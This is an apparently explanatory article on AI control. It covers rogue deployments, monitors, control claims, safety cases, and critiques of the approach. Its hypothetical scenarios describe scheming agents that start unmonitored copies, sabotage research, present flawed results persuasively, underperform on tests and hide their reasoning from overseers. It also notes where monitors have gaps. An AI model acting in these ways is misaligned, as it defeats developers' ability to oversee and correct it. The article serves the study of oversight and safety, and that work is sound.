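# AI control: keeping capable agents under oversight, and the evidence for claiming that they are controlled

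## What AI control is and what a control claim says

AI control is an approach to AI safety in which a developer runs its AI systems under measures meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the systems are misaligned (have aims the developer did not intend) and work against those measures. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the approach in a December 2023 paper. In 2024, Buck Shlegeris and Greenblatt made the general argument for it in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Since then, a government institute and several of the largest AI companies have taken up the idea, mainly for AI systems that companies use internally.

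### A coding agent inside an AI company

An agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a computer. For example, an engineer at the company that built the agent might ask it to find out why the training run for the company's next model keeps crashing. The agent reads the logs, searches the code, edits a few files and starts test jobs on the company's machines. Two hours later it returns a fix with a short summary. The engineer reads the summary and perhaps the changed lines. Nobody reads the several hundred steps in between unless someone has arranged for that.

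This is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model in its own work, often before release. It differs from selling the model to customers mainly in what the agent can reach. A customer's agent works on the customer's files, while the agent in the example works on its developer's source code, uses the developer's computing cluster, and may be able to reach its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

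Now suppose that the agent is misaligned. An agent's aim here means whatever its actions reliably work toward, which implies nothing about its inner life. The misalignment may be minor. If training rewarded the agent for passing tests, it may openly rewrite a test instead of repairing the bug. Scheming, which is worse, means covertly and strategically pursuing unintended aims, including by appearing well behaved. A scheming agent would fix the bug competently, as it had fixed the last fifty, and use one of its unread steps for something else. Shlegeris and Greenblatt reserve the word for pursuing one aim, eventually seizing power. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses it more loosely for any AI system that hides its strategies for pursuing other objectives.

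AI control is meant to guard against scheming, which is rarer and worse than what usually goes wrong with agents today. Google DeepMind has built a prototype monitor for its coding agents. A monitor is a person, program or AI model that reviews an agent's actions or reasoning for signs of harm. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) reported that after the prototype had reviewed a million coding tasks, most of the events it had flagged came from agents that had misread the request or were too eager to reach the user's goal.

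Much of that preparation concerns rogue deployments, which Redwood Research's *Reading List* describes as a frequent reference point for what control should prevent. Shlegeris introduced the term in June 2024, in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, for any deployment of a model without safety measures, whether the model itself, a thief or an employee starts it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a narrower definition that fits the coding agent better. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agent in the example would use its access to the cluster to start unrecorded copies of itself.

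Such copies could run in the company's own data centre or, if the weights get out, on machines elsewhere. Shlegeris suspects that copies inside the data centre are harder to prevent, since the company can guard against the weights getting out by capping how much data leaves. Copies inside are easier to shut down, though, because the company knows where the machines are and can switch them off. He singles out this step because an AI would have to take many actions to cause a catastrophe, unless it were wildly more capable than people, and each action gives the safety measures another chance to catch it. Starting an unwatched copy takes very few actions, and afterwards most of those chances are gone.

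### Alignment and control

Here, a model is aligned if it does not aim to cause harm, and controlled if it could not cause harm even if it tried. In *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026), Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI Safety & Alignment team at Google DeepMind, described control as the question of how to limit the harm if alignment, the first line of defence, fails.

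The relation between the two is easiest to see as a product:

P(catastrophe through scheming) = P(the model is scheming) × P(the measures fail, given that it is scheming)

Alignment work lowers the first factor and control work lowers the second. Redwood Research points out that a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if the developer has failed at both. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* includes both aims. AISI's autonomous systems team investigates whether safeguards and alignment are good enough that AI systems either do not attempt a catastrophe or cannot cause one.

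The two factors call for different evidence. Good behaviour is weak evidence that a model is aligned, because a scheming model would also behave well as long as it had nothing to gain by misbehaving. Control has an advantage here, which Redwood Research's *AI Control* describes in terms of capability and propensity. Researchers can measure whether a model is able to get past the safeguards (capability) without having to find out whether it is inclined to (propensity). A control evaluation tests whether a model could defeat a set of safeguards if it tried. In the form that Shlegeris and Greenblatt proposed, a red team (people who play the attacker) searches for strategies by which the model could cause the unacceptable outcome, tries to train the model to carry them out, and estimates how likely the outcome would then be. Earlier tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can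 copy itself and keep running unaided, amount to control evaluations with no safeguards in place.

Redwood Research and AISI both expect current control methods to fail for models far more capable than the humans and weaker AI models checking them. Beyond that point, safety has to come from alignment or from a method nobody has yet.

Control also differs from the safeguards that stop customers from misusing a model, such as filters on requests for help with a weapon. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* notes that those safeguards were not designed to withstand the model itself. A company could be excellent at refusing dangerous requests and still have no control over its own coding agents.

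### The comparison with dishonest employees

Security teams have long faced a version of this problem. A large company cannot ensure that none of its staff is dishonest, bribed or blackmailed, so a company that is serious about security assumes that some of them are and limits the damage they can do. For example, it has one person enter a payment and another approve it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt want AI developers to reason about scheming models in the same way. The security team lists the kinds of attacker it might plausibly face. It then argues that certain core properties, such as "the model weights don't leave our servers", would hold against each kind, even if the attacker followed the best strategy available.

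The comparison fits definitions that security specialists already use. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, describes an insider as someone who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access in ways that could cause harm, and notes that "entity" could equally well replace "person" in the definition. Insiders are hard to defend against because their access is legitimate. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Shlegeris (2025) contrasts them with outsiders such as Facebook's users, against whom a company can defend itself mostly with fixed, fully automated restrictions on what they can do. A company cannot restrict its coding agent this way in everything it does, because the agent is useless unless it can edit code and start jobs.

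In other respects the comparison is loose. As Kahn notes, agents can act much faster than a rogue employee and on a larger scale. Assigning permissions by role is a less obvious difficulty. Companies usually give permissions by job, so a systems administrator has privileges that a receptionist lacks, and some software vendors now propose to give each agent the permissions of the person it works for. Four Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, told Kahn that this stops working once work is heavily automated, because it becomes unclear whom an agent is working for and one agent may do tasks that belong to many roles. Flynn would rather have permissions that change with the task, so an agent allowed to open a database for one task could be denied access a few minutes later on another.

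A further difference makes control harder than the analogy with employees suggests. Dishonest employees are usually few and have to find each other, but a company's agents may all be copies of one model, so if one is scheming, the others probably are too. Shlegeris and Greenblatt themselves list collusion between AIs among the core reasons to expect control to be difficult.

### Four kinds of measure

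Redwood Research groups the measures into four broad kinds. The first is human review, in which people check an agent's work or approve consequential actions beforehand. This is slow and expensive, so it covers only a fraction of what agents do. Automated monitoring, which costs less, is meant to cover the rest. Programs or other AI models follow the agents' work and refer anything suspicious for a more careful check.

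Limits on access reduce what an agent can reach or know. They include containment, such as isolation from the internet, and giving sensitive jobs to a weaker model that the developer has more reason to trust. Security is the ordinary hardening of a company's computers, which leaves an agent fewer ways around the other measures.

AISI argues that developers already practise a minimal form of control whenever they require human approval for an agent's actions or red-team their own safeguards.

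### From one paper to company practice

*AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion* (December 2023) tested safeguards in a simple programming setting, with weaker trusted models overseeing a stronger untrusted one. When Shlegeris and Greenblatt wrote their essay, they knew of no other research that had run control evaluations.

AISI did much to change that. In April 2025 it presented a paper on evaluating control for agents. The paper sorts models by their ability to scheme, from those that can't do it competently to those that would do it vastly better than any human, and discusses what safeguards each level needs. AISI also contributed a sketch of a safety case for control (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and ControlArena, a growing collection of environments in which researchers can test safeguards. It has separate teams for control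 and alignment. By 2026 it also had a Control Red Team, according to the job notice *Sub Team Lead*, which presents partnerships as the team's way of influencing control measures directly.

Of the developers, Google DeepMind has adopted the idea most explicitly. On June 18, 2026, it published an AI Control Roadmap for the agents it deploys within Google. The plan keeps alignment as the primary defence and adds a second layer that treats those agents as potentially misaligned, as a company would treat a possible rogue employee who already has access to the office. Flynn told Kahn that a significant amount of the plan was in place or under way, although the document is labelled "v0.1". On November 18, 2026, OpenAI described a similar mixture in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which lists alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. It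 calls for sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring in internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment in external deployment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its assessment in early 2026.

These are mostly the companies' own accounts of their plans and practices, and they don't show whether the measures work. Settling that requires a claim precise enough to be proved wrong.

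### The six elements of a control claim

A control claim is a statement that a given system, in a given deployment, is unlikely to cause a named outcome even if it tries. Here is a vague one, invented but of a familiar type:

> Our internal coding agents are under control.

And here is a complete one, about an imaginary model M:

> From January 1 to March 31, 2027, model M will work as a coding agent on our research cluster under the permissions and monitors in force on January 1. Even if every copy of M is scheming and the copies cooperate, the probability is below 1 in 1,000 that during this period M starts a rogue deployment that survives for more than an hour.

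| Element | The complete claim | What the vague claim leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Model M, all copies | Which models, and whether next month's version counts |
| Deployment | Coding work on the research cluster, with listed permissions and monitors | What the agents can reach, and who or what is watching |
| Behaviour assumed | Every copy schemes, and the copies cooperate | Whether the agents are merely clumsy or are working against the safeguards |
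| Outcome | A rogue deployment that survives for more than an hour | Which harm: stolen weights, sabotaged research, deleted data |
| Probability | Below 1 in 1,000, given scheming | How unlikely, and whether the figure already counts on the model being aligned |
| Period | January 1 to March 31, 2027 | A day, a year, or for as long as the company exists |

An outsider could investigate the complete claim and find it false, but the vague one is hard to refute because the company could say after almost any incident that it had meant something else.

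A control claim applies to a particular system in a particular deployment. Shlegeris and Greenblatt use the word "control" for a set of safety techniques relative to the capabilities of a particular model, so a claim about M lapses if the company replaces M with a stronger model. It also lapses if the company gives M more permissions. One of the three figures that Google DeepMind tracks is coverage, the fraction of agent traffic that it monitors. If a few teams run the agent on a private, unmonitored setup, a claim based on the monitored traffic does not hold for them.

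The field has not settled on one standard for what behaviour to assume from the model. Redwood Research assumes that the model schemes persistently and that the red team is at least as good as the model at finding attacks. AISI considers it unlikely that near-term models could find the best response to a set of safeguards, and argues that developers can use what they know of a model's limits to choose cheaper measures. That seems reasonable as economics, but it makes the claim depend more on measuring those limits accurately. If the model is more capable than its tests showed, perhaps because it held back, the claim is no longer supported. Anyone making a control claim should at least state which assumption it rests on.

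A control claim needs a specific outcome because measures that prevent one harm may do nothing about another. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind's taxonomy separates loss of control (such as a hidden, unmonitored deployment), work sabotage (such as quietly degrading safety research) and direct harm (such as stealing weights or destroying critical assets). Excellent limits on outgoing data would help prevent the theft of weights, but not sabotage. Shah told Kahn that an agent might sabotage work simply by presenting flawed results persuasively, which is among the hardest of these harms to detect.

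It also matters whether a failed attempt counts against the claim. For Shlegeris and Greenblatt, it does not. They want a scheming AI not to cause a catastrophe before its developer catches it, and they count catching it in the act as a success. This is why the example specifies an hour. The claim still holds if the company shuts down an attempt after ten minutes, even though the attempt would be alarming evidence of misalignment.

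A control claim can be accurate and still mislead through the probability it reports. Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that its model is scheming and a 5% chance that the control measures fail if it is. The developer might multiply these and publish 0.5% as "the risk". But only the 5% concerns control, and a reader who trusts the alignment training less than the developer does needs that figure. The probability in a control claim should therefore be conditional on scheming, as it is in the example.

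Even a conditional figure deserves some suspicion if it comes straight from a test. When control evaluations put the chance of catastrophe given scheming below 1%, two researchers at Redwood Research guess that the real chance is more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation may have missed good attacks or mismeasured the model. If their guess is even roughly right, the imaginary claim's figure of 1 in 1,000 is far lower than such tests could support by themselves.

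The period a control claim covers also matters. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per day adds up to about 3.6% over a year if the days are independent. A claim can also become outdated as models and permissions change.

METR's published conclusion is a real example to compare with the list. METR found that internal agents at the time of the assessment plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. The systems are the companies' internal agents, the deployment is their use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the outcome is a rogue deployment graded by how robust it is, and the window ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR gives the probability only in words. A control claim would have assumed the worst about the agents' behaviour, but METR investigated motive as an open question,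 so only the second half of the finding, about what the agents lacked the means to do, comes close to being a control claim. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to rise substantially in the coming months, which would weaken that half, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

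## Arguments for and against relying on control

In their 2024 essay for Redwood Research, Shlegeris and Greenblatt argue that AI companies should invest at least about as much in control as in alignment. Their argument covers what they call early transformatively useful AI, the first systems able to substantially reduce the risk from later ones, probably by speeding up research by a large factor (they suggest 30). They don't expect control to work for every future system. They hope to use these early systems for safety research while people can still control them, and to use that research to make later ones safe.

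### Two failures instead of one

Take a developer who thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming, and a 5% chance of a catastrophe if it is. The risk of catastrophe through scheming is then

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%.

If the developer had no control measures and a scheming model were sure to succeed, the risk would equal the full 20% chance that the model is scheming. Halving either that chance or the chance that a scheming model succeeds would halve the risk, so the developer can work on whichever is easier to lower.

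The 5% assumes scheming, so it can't be estimated from everyday experience. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the harmful mistakes that agents make by accident. A scheming agent would choose when to act and hide what it did, so the same monitor might catch only 40% of its attempts. The product would then be 0.20 × 0.60, or 12%, and years of data on accidents would not have revealed it.

Multiplying average probabilities across companies can understate the risk that a model is scheming and control measures fail. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with a 10% chance of a scheming model and a 1% chance that their measures fail. The other half are careless, with chances of 30% and 9%. The averages are 20% and 5%, which suggests a risk of 1%. The true average risk is 1.4%, because scheming models occur mostly at the companies with weak measures, so the measures fail for 7% of scheming models.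 Whatever makes a company bad at alignment probably makes it worse at control too, so the two safeguards are less independent than they look.

### Testing abilities instead of motives

Shlegeris and Greenblatt give an example of how a scheming model could spoil a test of its motives. A researcher trains a model to misbehave in certain situations, then trains it to be honest about other matters, and checks whether the honesty extends to the misbehaviour. If the model was scheming from the start, it might act honest during the check so that the researcher adopts a training method that doesn't work.

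Tests of ability have a milder version of the problem, since a model can underperform on purpose. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect developers to cope with this for the first very useful systems, because the people playing the attacker have large advantages over the model. They can work as a team for months and try another idea when one fails. A real scheming model knows less about the safeguards and may get only one attempt. So if a competent red team finds no way to cause the outcome, the model probably wouldn't either.

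The authors don't expect developers to completely rule out missed attacks or hidden abilities. They also assume that models do most of their long reasoning in text that people can read. A model that could plan at length in an unreadable form would be at much less of a disadvantage, and they list this among the main reasons even early systems might be uncontrollable.

### What a catch is worth

Control is much easier if catching a misbehaving model counts as a success, because the measures then need to hold only until they expose the model. Shlegeris and Greenblatt justify this standard by arguing that once a company has caught its model trying to escape, nobody can dismiss misalignment as speculation, and the company is far more likely to shut the model down until it has a credible fix.

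That last step is a prediction about how people will act, which no control evaluation tests. The company might retrain the model until the behaviour disappears and carry on. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for eleven days in autumn 2026 after one gained limited internet access. This is some evidence that developers do react, but it is much less than waiting for a credible solution.

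### Why no breakthrough should be needed

The essay claims that control needs no scientific breakthrough, and this claim depends on accepting only techniques that rely on the model being unable to do something. The essay excludes methods that depend on how a model represents danger internally, or on how its training carries over to new situations, because a scheming model might not have the properties those methods need. The remaining work is close to ordinary security engineering. The developer tests the safeguards using the actual model it plans to run, fixes the weaknesses it finds, and tests again.

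Shlegeris and Greenblatt compare an AI developer to Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that has protected enormous holdings even though many people would profit from robbing it. The developer's problem is easier in one way, because a thief whom Coinbase blocks can come back under a new address, whereas a model whose attempt the developer notices doesn't get to refine it. They still judge the AI problem to be harder overall.

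They also expect control to take perhaps 10% of an AI company's resources once AI assistance doubles the company's speed. That point may have arrived. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Although the 10% figure is a rough estimate, outsiders can use it to ask a company how much of its resources go to control.

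### Where control stops working

The strategy depends on models becoming useful enough to transform safety research before they become too capable to control. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect models to be very dangerous by the time they are that useful. The skills that make an AI a good researcher (planning, programming, broad knowledge, understanding its own situation) are largely the skills it would need to survive and gain influence on its own.

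Control therefore requires a range of ability in which a model is useful, dangerous and still controllable. The authors think this range exists because very little safety research calls for superhuman hacking or persuasion. Those are among the skills they worry about most, along with manipulating scientific results and arguments. If a model became so superhuman at one of these skills that a team of experts couldn't understand its methods after months of study, people couldn't check its work and a red team couldn't estimate what it might do. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, likewise sees strategies beyond human reach as the central difficulty in closing off an AI's routes to power.

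Shlegeris and Greenblatt say their belief in a workable range is hard to justify briefly. They hold it mostly because they thought through many cases and found that a careful company could usually cope.

The essay offers only one ground for confidence that a model isn't scheming, which is that the model isn't capable enough to scheme. The trusted models that do the checking therefore can't keep improving along with the models they check. People aren't getting much better at checking either, so the gap between the checkers and the models they check widens with every advance at the frontier, unless alignment research produces some other ground for trust.

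### How long the workable range may last

The best-known measure of how fast the frontier moves is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

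P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on November 20 that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In January 2026, METR had estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days (4.3 months), so the pace has, if anything, picked up.

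If the doubling every 3.6 months continued, the 27 hours would become roughly 85 in six months and 270 in a year, which is nearly seven working weeks. Shlegeris and Greenblatt thought that if companies developed AI as fast as possible, the first uncontrollable system might well arrive only six months to a year after the first useful, controllable one, which they considered too short a gap.

In their own illustration of how much time would be enough, control takes three months to set up and AI then does 30 years of research 30 times as fast, so the whole project takes a year and three months. A far stronger AI, with a speed-up of 3,000, would finish the research in a few days, but setup would still take three months. The stronger system therefore saves only about a year and is far more dangerous.

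METR's trend makes the same example less reassuring, because time horizons would grow about eighteenfold over fifteen months. A developer that kept replacing its models during the project would end it with systems very different from the ones its safeguards were built for. The plan works only if the developer stops at a model it can control and keeps using it, even while competitors move on. Shlegeris and Greenblatt hope that the leading companies will be one to three years ahead of everyone else and will use some of that lead to wait.

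Time horizons can't show where the limit lies. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to the ability to defeat a given set of safeguards. The horizons are also based on a 50% chance of success, and a model that would be shut down after one failure needs much better odds. With β set to 1 for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of succeeding at tasks of just under seven hours, but a 99% chance only at tasks of about 16 minutes.

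The measurements are also uncertain, though most of the criticism leaves the trend intact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is a little over four months of progress at the current pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. The early jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the later one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Recent models are well past that early range, so their progress is probably not an artefact of it.

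*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It compares projections of this kind with data from real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. If task lengths in real work followed METR's doubling time, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about a year and a half, but Naam finds that they are growing far more slowly and that the gap is widening. Slower growth would give control more time, but it would also make the systems less useful for the research that is supposed to justify running them.

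### Wentworth's objection: slop, not scheming

The best-known case against the strategy is John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that control addresses only a small part of the problem, though he doesn't dispute that it can work. He says control research covers only deliberate scheming, and only in the first transformatively useful systems. He expects most of the danger to come from other kinds of failure and from later systems.

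The argument uses a simple two-stage model in which early transformative AI, at roughly human level, is followed by superintelligence, which is far more capable than any human. Wentworth expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone solves certain hard technical problems before building it. The early systems matter mainly because people hope to use them to solve those problems, so the first stage goes well only if the systems actually solve them.

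Wentworth thinks the typical path to disaster involves no scheming. A company asks its AI to work out how to align a superintelligence, and the AI returns "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can test the answer safely, because testing it would mean building the superintelligence. The company's alignment team has spent its time on present-day models and doesn't spot the error. Believing it has a solution, the company builds the superintelligence and discovers the error too late.

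Using an AI for alignment research can go wrong in many ways. The AI may flatter researchers by producing clever arguments for their favourite ideas. If they ask it to criticise its own proposal, it may give them arguments that satisfy them but contain a fatal gap, because such arguments are easier to find than a real solution. Management may want the alignment team only for show. Researchers may also conclude, correctly, that the AI isn't scheming, and its answers may still be wrong.

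Control misses all of these because it is designed to guard against an adversary. A monitor that catches every attempt at sabotage would still let through a mistaken proof offered honestly and confidently. The 1% that control lowers in the earlier calculation covers only catastrophe through scheming. If the risk from everything else is 30%, reducing that 1% to zero changes the total little. Wentworth accepts that estimates of 2% to 20% for successful scheming by early AI are sensible, but believes that most of the risk comes from other sources.

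Wentworth also doubts that lessons from early systems will carry over to later ones. If a future AI's reasoning were as long as the written record of an entire society, people could read only a small part of it. Some of it would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were not pursuing a harmful goal, much as a charity can talk constantly about reducing poverty while its actual effects are quite different. Overseers would therefore learn very little from methods that rely on reading the model's reasoning.

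METR's November results give this objection some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The same models do very well on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The discussion under Wentworth's post includes almost exactly this prediction, that AI would produce breakthroughs where success is easy to verify and slop in alignment, because training rewards whatever convinces the evaluator. But these are only two tests from one point in time, and Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

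### The reply from control's advocates

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Shlegeris called it a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he was not persuaded that control should get less than, say, 20% of all safety research. He thought it was plainly good to stop scheming systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research, and that anyone who would leave that problem alone had the burden of proof. He admitted that he had not justified a number for the problem's importance anywhere, partly because doing so would require detailed forecasts, such as whether escaped AIs might push companies into building a superintelligence that they would otherwise have put off.

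He also denied that control was ever meant as a complete plan, and called it a tractable way to make the situation safer. The 2024 essay supports him on this, since it recommends both lines of defence and urges companies to put off building wildly superintelligent AI while weaker systems can do the work.

A commenter tried to settle the matter by assigning invented risks of disaster to Wentworth's two stages, 10% for the first and 99% for the second. They assumed that a billion dollars spent in either field would roughly halve the odds of disaster.

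| Extra spending | First-stage risk | Second-stage risk | Chance of surviving both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 99% | 0.9% |
| On control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| On alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.8% |

The commenter concluded that both kinds of spending are worth billions and that the model is not an argument against control. But in the model, alignment spending gains 0.9 percentage points and control spending gains 0.05. That ratio of 18 to 1 is much closer to Wentworth's conclusion. Getting safely through the first stage helps only if the second stage also goes well. If the second-stage risk were 50%, the ratio would fall to about 6 to 1, and if both stages were equally risky, the two kinds of spending would be equally good.

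Shlegeris rejects the table's assumption that control does nothing for the second stage, because he counts getting useful research out of scheming models as part of control. If control also reduced the second-stage risk from 99% to 98%, it would be worth slightly more than alignment in this example. But he considers getting good research out of models that aren't scheming a separate problem, so control can improve the research only to the extent that sabotage, rather than honest error, would have spoiled it.

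The disagreement depends on how likely early systems are to scheme and how hard scheming would be to fix. About eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that the two of them had identified this crux but never debated it. On the evidence so far, Wentworth has the stronger argument about priorities if scheming is rare, but control would still be needed. A company needs research that is both free of sabotage and correct, and it can't tell in advance which of the two it will fail to get.

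### A reason to keep running a dangerous model

Some critics fear that control would make things worse. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, Kulveit (2025) guesses that control makes little difference if alignment is going well, but that if alignment is going badly, control may mostly prevent the medium-sized disasters that would have alarmed everyone. That would leave small incidents that change nothing and, eventually, a full takeover. Kulveit assumes that taking over the world is already hard for any single agent, since overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, is not easy. Many attempts that a developer's safeguards would stop would therefore have failed anyway, in public and with bearable damage.

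Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is a mild example. Its strange behaviour unsettled many people outside the AI companies, and good control measures would probably have kept them from seeing it.

Control can also help reveal misalignment. A developer that watches its agents closely should collect more evidence of it than one that doesn't, so it would be odd if the best way to alert the world were to stop watching and wait for damage. But a disaster is public, whereas only a few employees know about an alert in a company's monitoring system until the company decides to publish it. This argument for control is therefore much stronger if companies have to report what they catch.

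The objection also has a commercial version. If scheming models do poor work, companies have a reason to fix them or to stop. Control that makes such models productive removes that reason, and one commenter feared that it would speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on safety. Someone replied in the same thread that this argument counts against anything that gives developers more options, but conceded that this doesn't make the argument wrong.

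The essay itself makes the worry plausible. Shlegeris and Greenblatt accept that if inaction posed a grave risk, a developer might have to use control to run a model that it knows is catastrophically misaligned. They mean this as an exception, but a company under competitive pressure may often decide that it applies, since the company can always present a rival's progress as a risk of inaction.

Their main proposed protection against this is for companies to commit publicly to controlling every model that could plausibly scheme, including those used internally, until there is an extremely solid argument for alignment. They suggest that regulation or international agreements could later require control. They also object to calling a controlled system "aligned", because people who believe a system is aligned may stop watching it. A developer could still continue too long, but others would have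 a standard by which to object.

Control makes the situation more dangerous if the developer would otherwise have stopped, but safer if the developer would otherwise have run the same model with weaker safeguards. The speed at which companies have built and deployed agents suggests that the second case is more common.

### Whether control could wrong the AI

The remaining objection is that forcing large numbers of unwilling AI systems to work under constant surveillance could be a serious wrong if they have moral standing, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. A critic in the discussion of Wentworth's post called this "a potential moral horror". The critic would accept some of it to prevent human extinction, but not for a strategy that would probably fail anyway.

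A defender of control replied sympathetically that the techniques don't look morally problematic, unless it is wrong to frustrate an AI's desire to take over. The reply is convincing about takeover, since preventing someone from seizing power does them no injustice, but it answers only part of the objection. Shlegeris and Greenblatt imagine a model that may be given false information, may face staged situations at any moment, and is retrained when it makes mistakes. If such a system had interests, deceiving it and changing its aims against its will might matter morally, even though a takeover would have been wrong.

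Another reply is that it would be bad if AI systems didn't want to do the work for any reward people were willing to offer, but that control would not make this much worse. On this view, control would work like enforcing a contract, though it would also weaken the AI's position in any negotiation. If the AI has moral standing, that weaker position is a large part of the objection to controlling it.

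Some advocates therefore want to pay the AI systems, or to store their weights so that people can compensate them later. Carlsmith treats such offers as a second way to influence an AI, alongside restricting its options, because a developer can make good behaviour lead to outcomes that the AI prefers. This might serve both safety and fairness, but it is hard to combine with control as the 2024 essay describes it, because a model that regularly meets staged situations has little reason to believe an offer. A developer that wants the model to believe its promises would have to keep some channel of communication free of tests and lies, and accept any resulting loss of security.

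## How a control claim is argued and put into numbers

A company that makes a control claim has to persuade people who did not run its tests and may not trust it. Older industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and car makers, hospitals and offshore installations have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and OpenAI has guidelines for writing them.

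### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with one claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until each is small enough to check. Evidence, such as test results or logs, supports the smallest claims, and each piece of evidence comes with an argument for why it supports its claim.

Suppose a company claims that its monitor receives every command its coding agent runs. The evidence is a week in which the monitor's log matched the computers' log line by line. The argument is that the computers' log is complete and that the week was typical. A defeater is a reason that a step in the case would fail, such as a tool whose commands appear in neither log. The logs would then match even though the claim was false. Because the company has written out its reasoning, a critic can point to the step that fails.

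*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to catastrophic risks from AI. The developer says what it wants to deploy and where, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting (for example, that no outsider can steal the weights). It then divides the deployment into small units, such as one agent with its monitor, and estimates the risk from each unit alone and from several together. The case succeeds if the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period stays below a threshold. The paper's example threshold is 0.1%, the same figure as in the imaginary claim about model M.

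### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

Clymer and colleagues sort the safety arguments a developer could make into four kinds, using the example of why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't walk yet (inability), may be in jail (control), or may simply not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security service may say that the diamond is safe (deference).

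In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A red team lists strategies that would cause the outcome and designs harmless stand-in tasks that a model would have to master first. The developer then trains the model on human demonstrations of those tasks, in case it is hiding its ability, and shows that it still fails. The developer also tests the model on easier versions to see how far it is from succeeding, and a large distance makes the argument much stronger.

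A control argument has the same structure, except that the safeguards stay on. The developer has to show that the model can't get past them.

A trustworthiness argument is the claim that a model reliably won't cause harm even though it could. It holds only if the model's good behaviour in tests continues in deployment, where the model will meet rare inputs and conditions that the tests didn't cover. Scheming is the hardest possibility to exclude, and Clymer and colleagues think that excluding it will probably require fundamental research advances.

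A deference argument relies on AI advisers whose judgement about safety is at least as good as human decision-makers'. It has the same difficulties as a trustworthiness argument, because it requires one about the advisers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four types of argument in this order as systems become more capable. They rated sixteen example arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how strong they could be and how well they would apply to more powerful systems. None received the top rating on all three. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that early cases would rely on inability arguments, and noted that the other types lacked well-established methods.

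Companies can already rely less on the argument that AI systems are unable to cause certain harmful outcomes. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that evaluations strongly suggested AI systems were unable to escape to an unmonitored server. Two years later, METR found that internal agents plausibly had the means to start small rogue deployments. Companies therefore need control arguments now, whether or not the methods are ready.

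A control claim assumes that M is scheming, so the company can't support it by arguing that M is trustworthy. The company may still have to argue that the weaker model monitoring M is trustworthy or too limited to scheme.

### A claim tree for the coding agent

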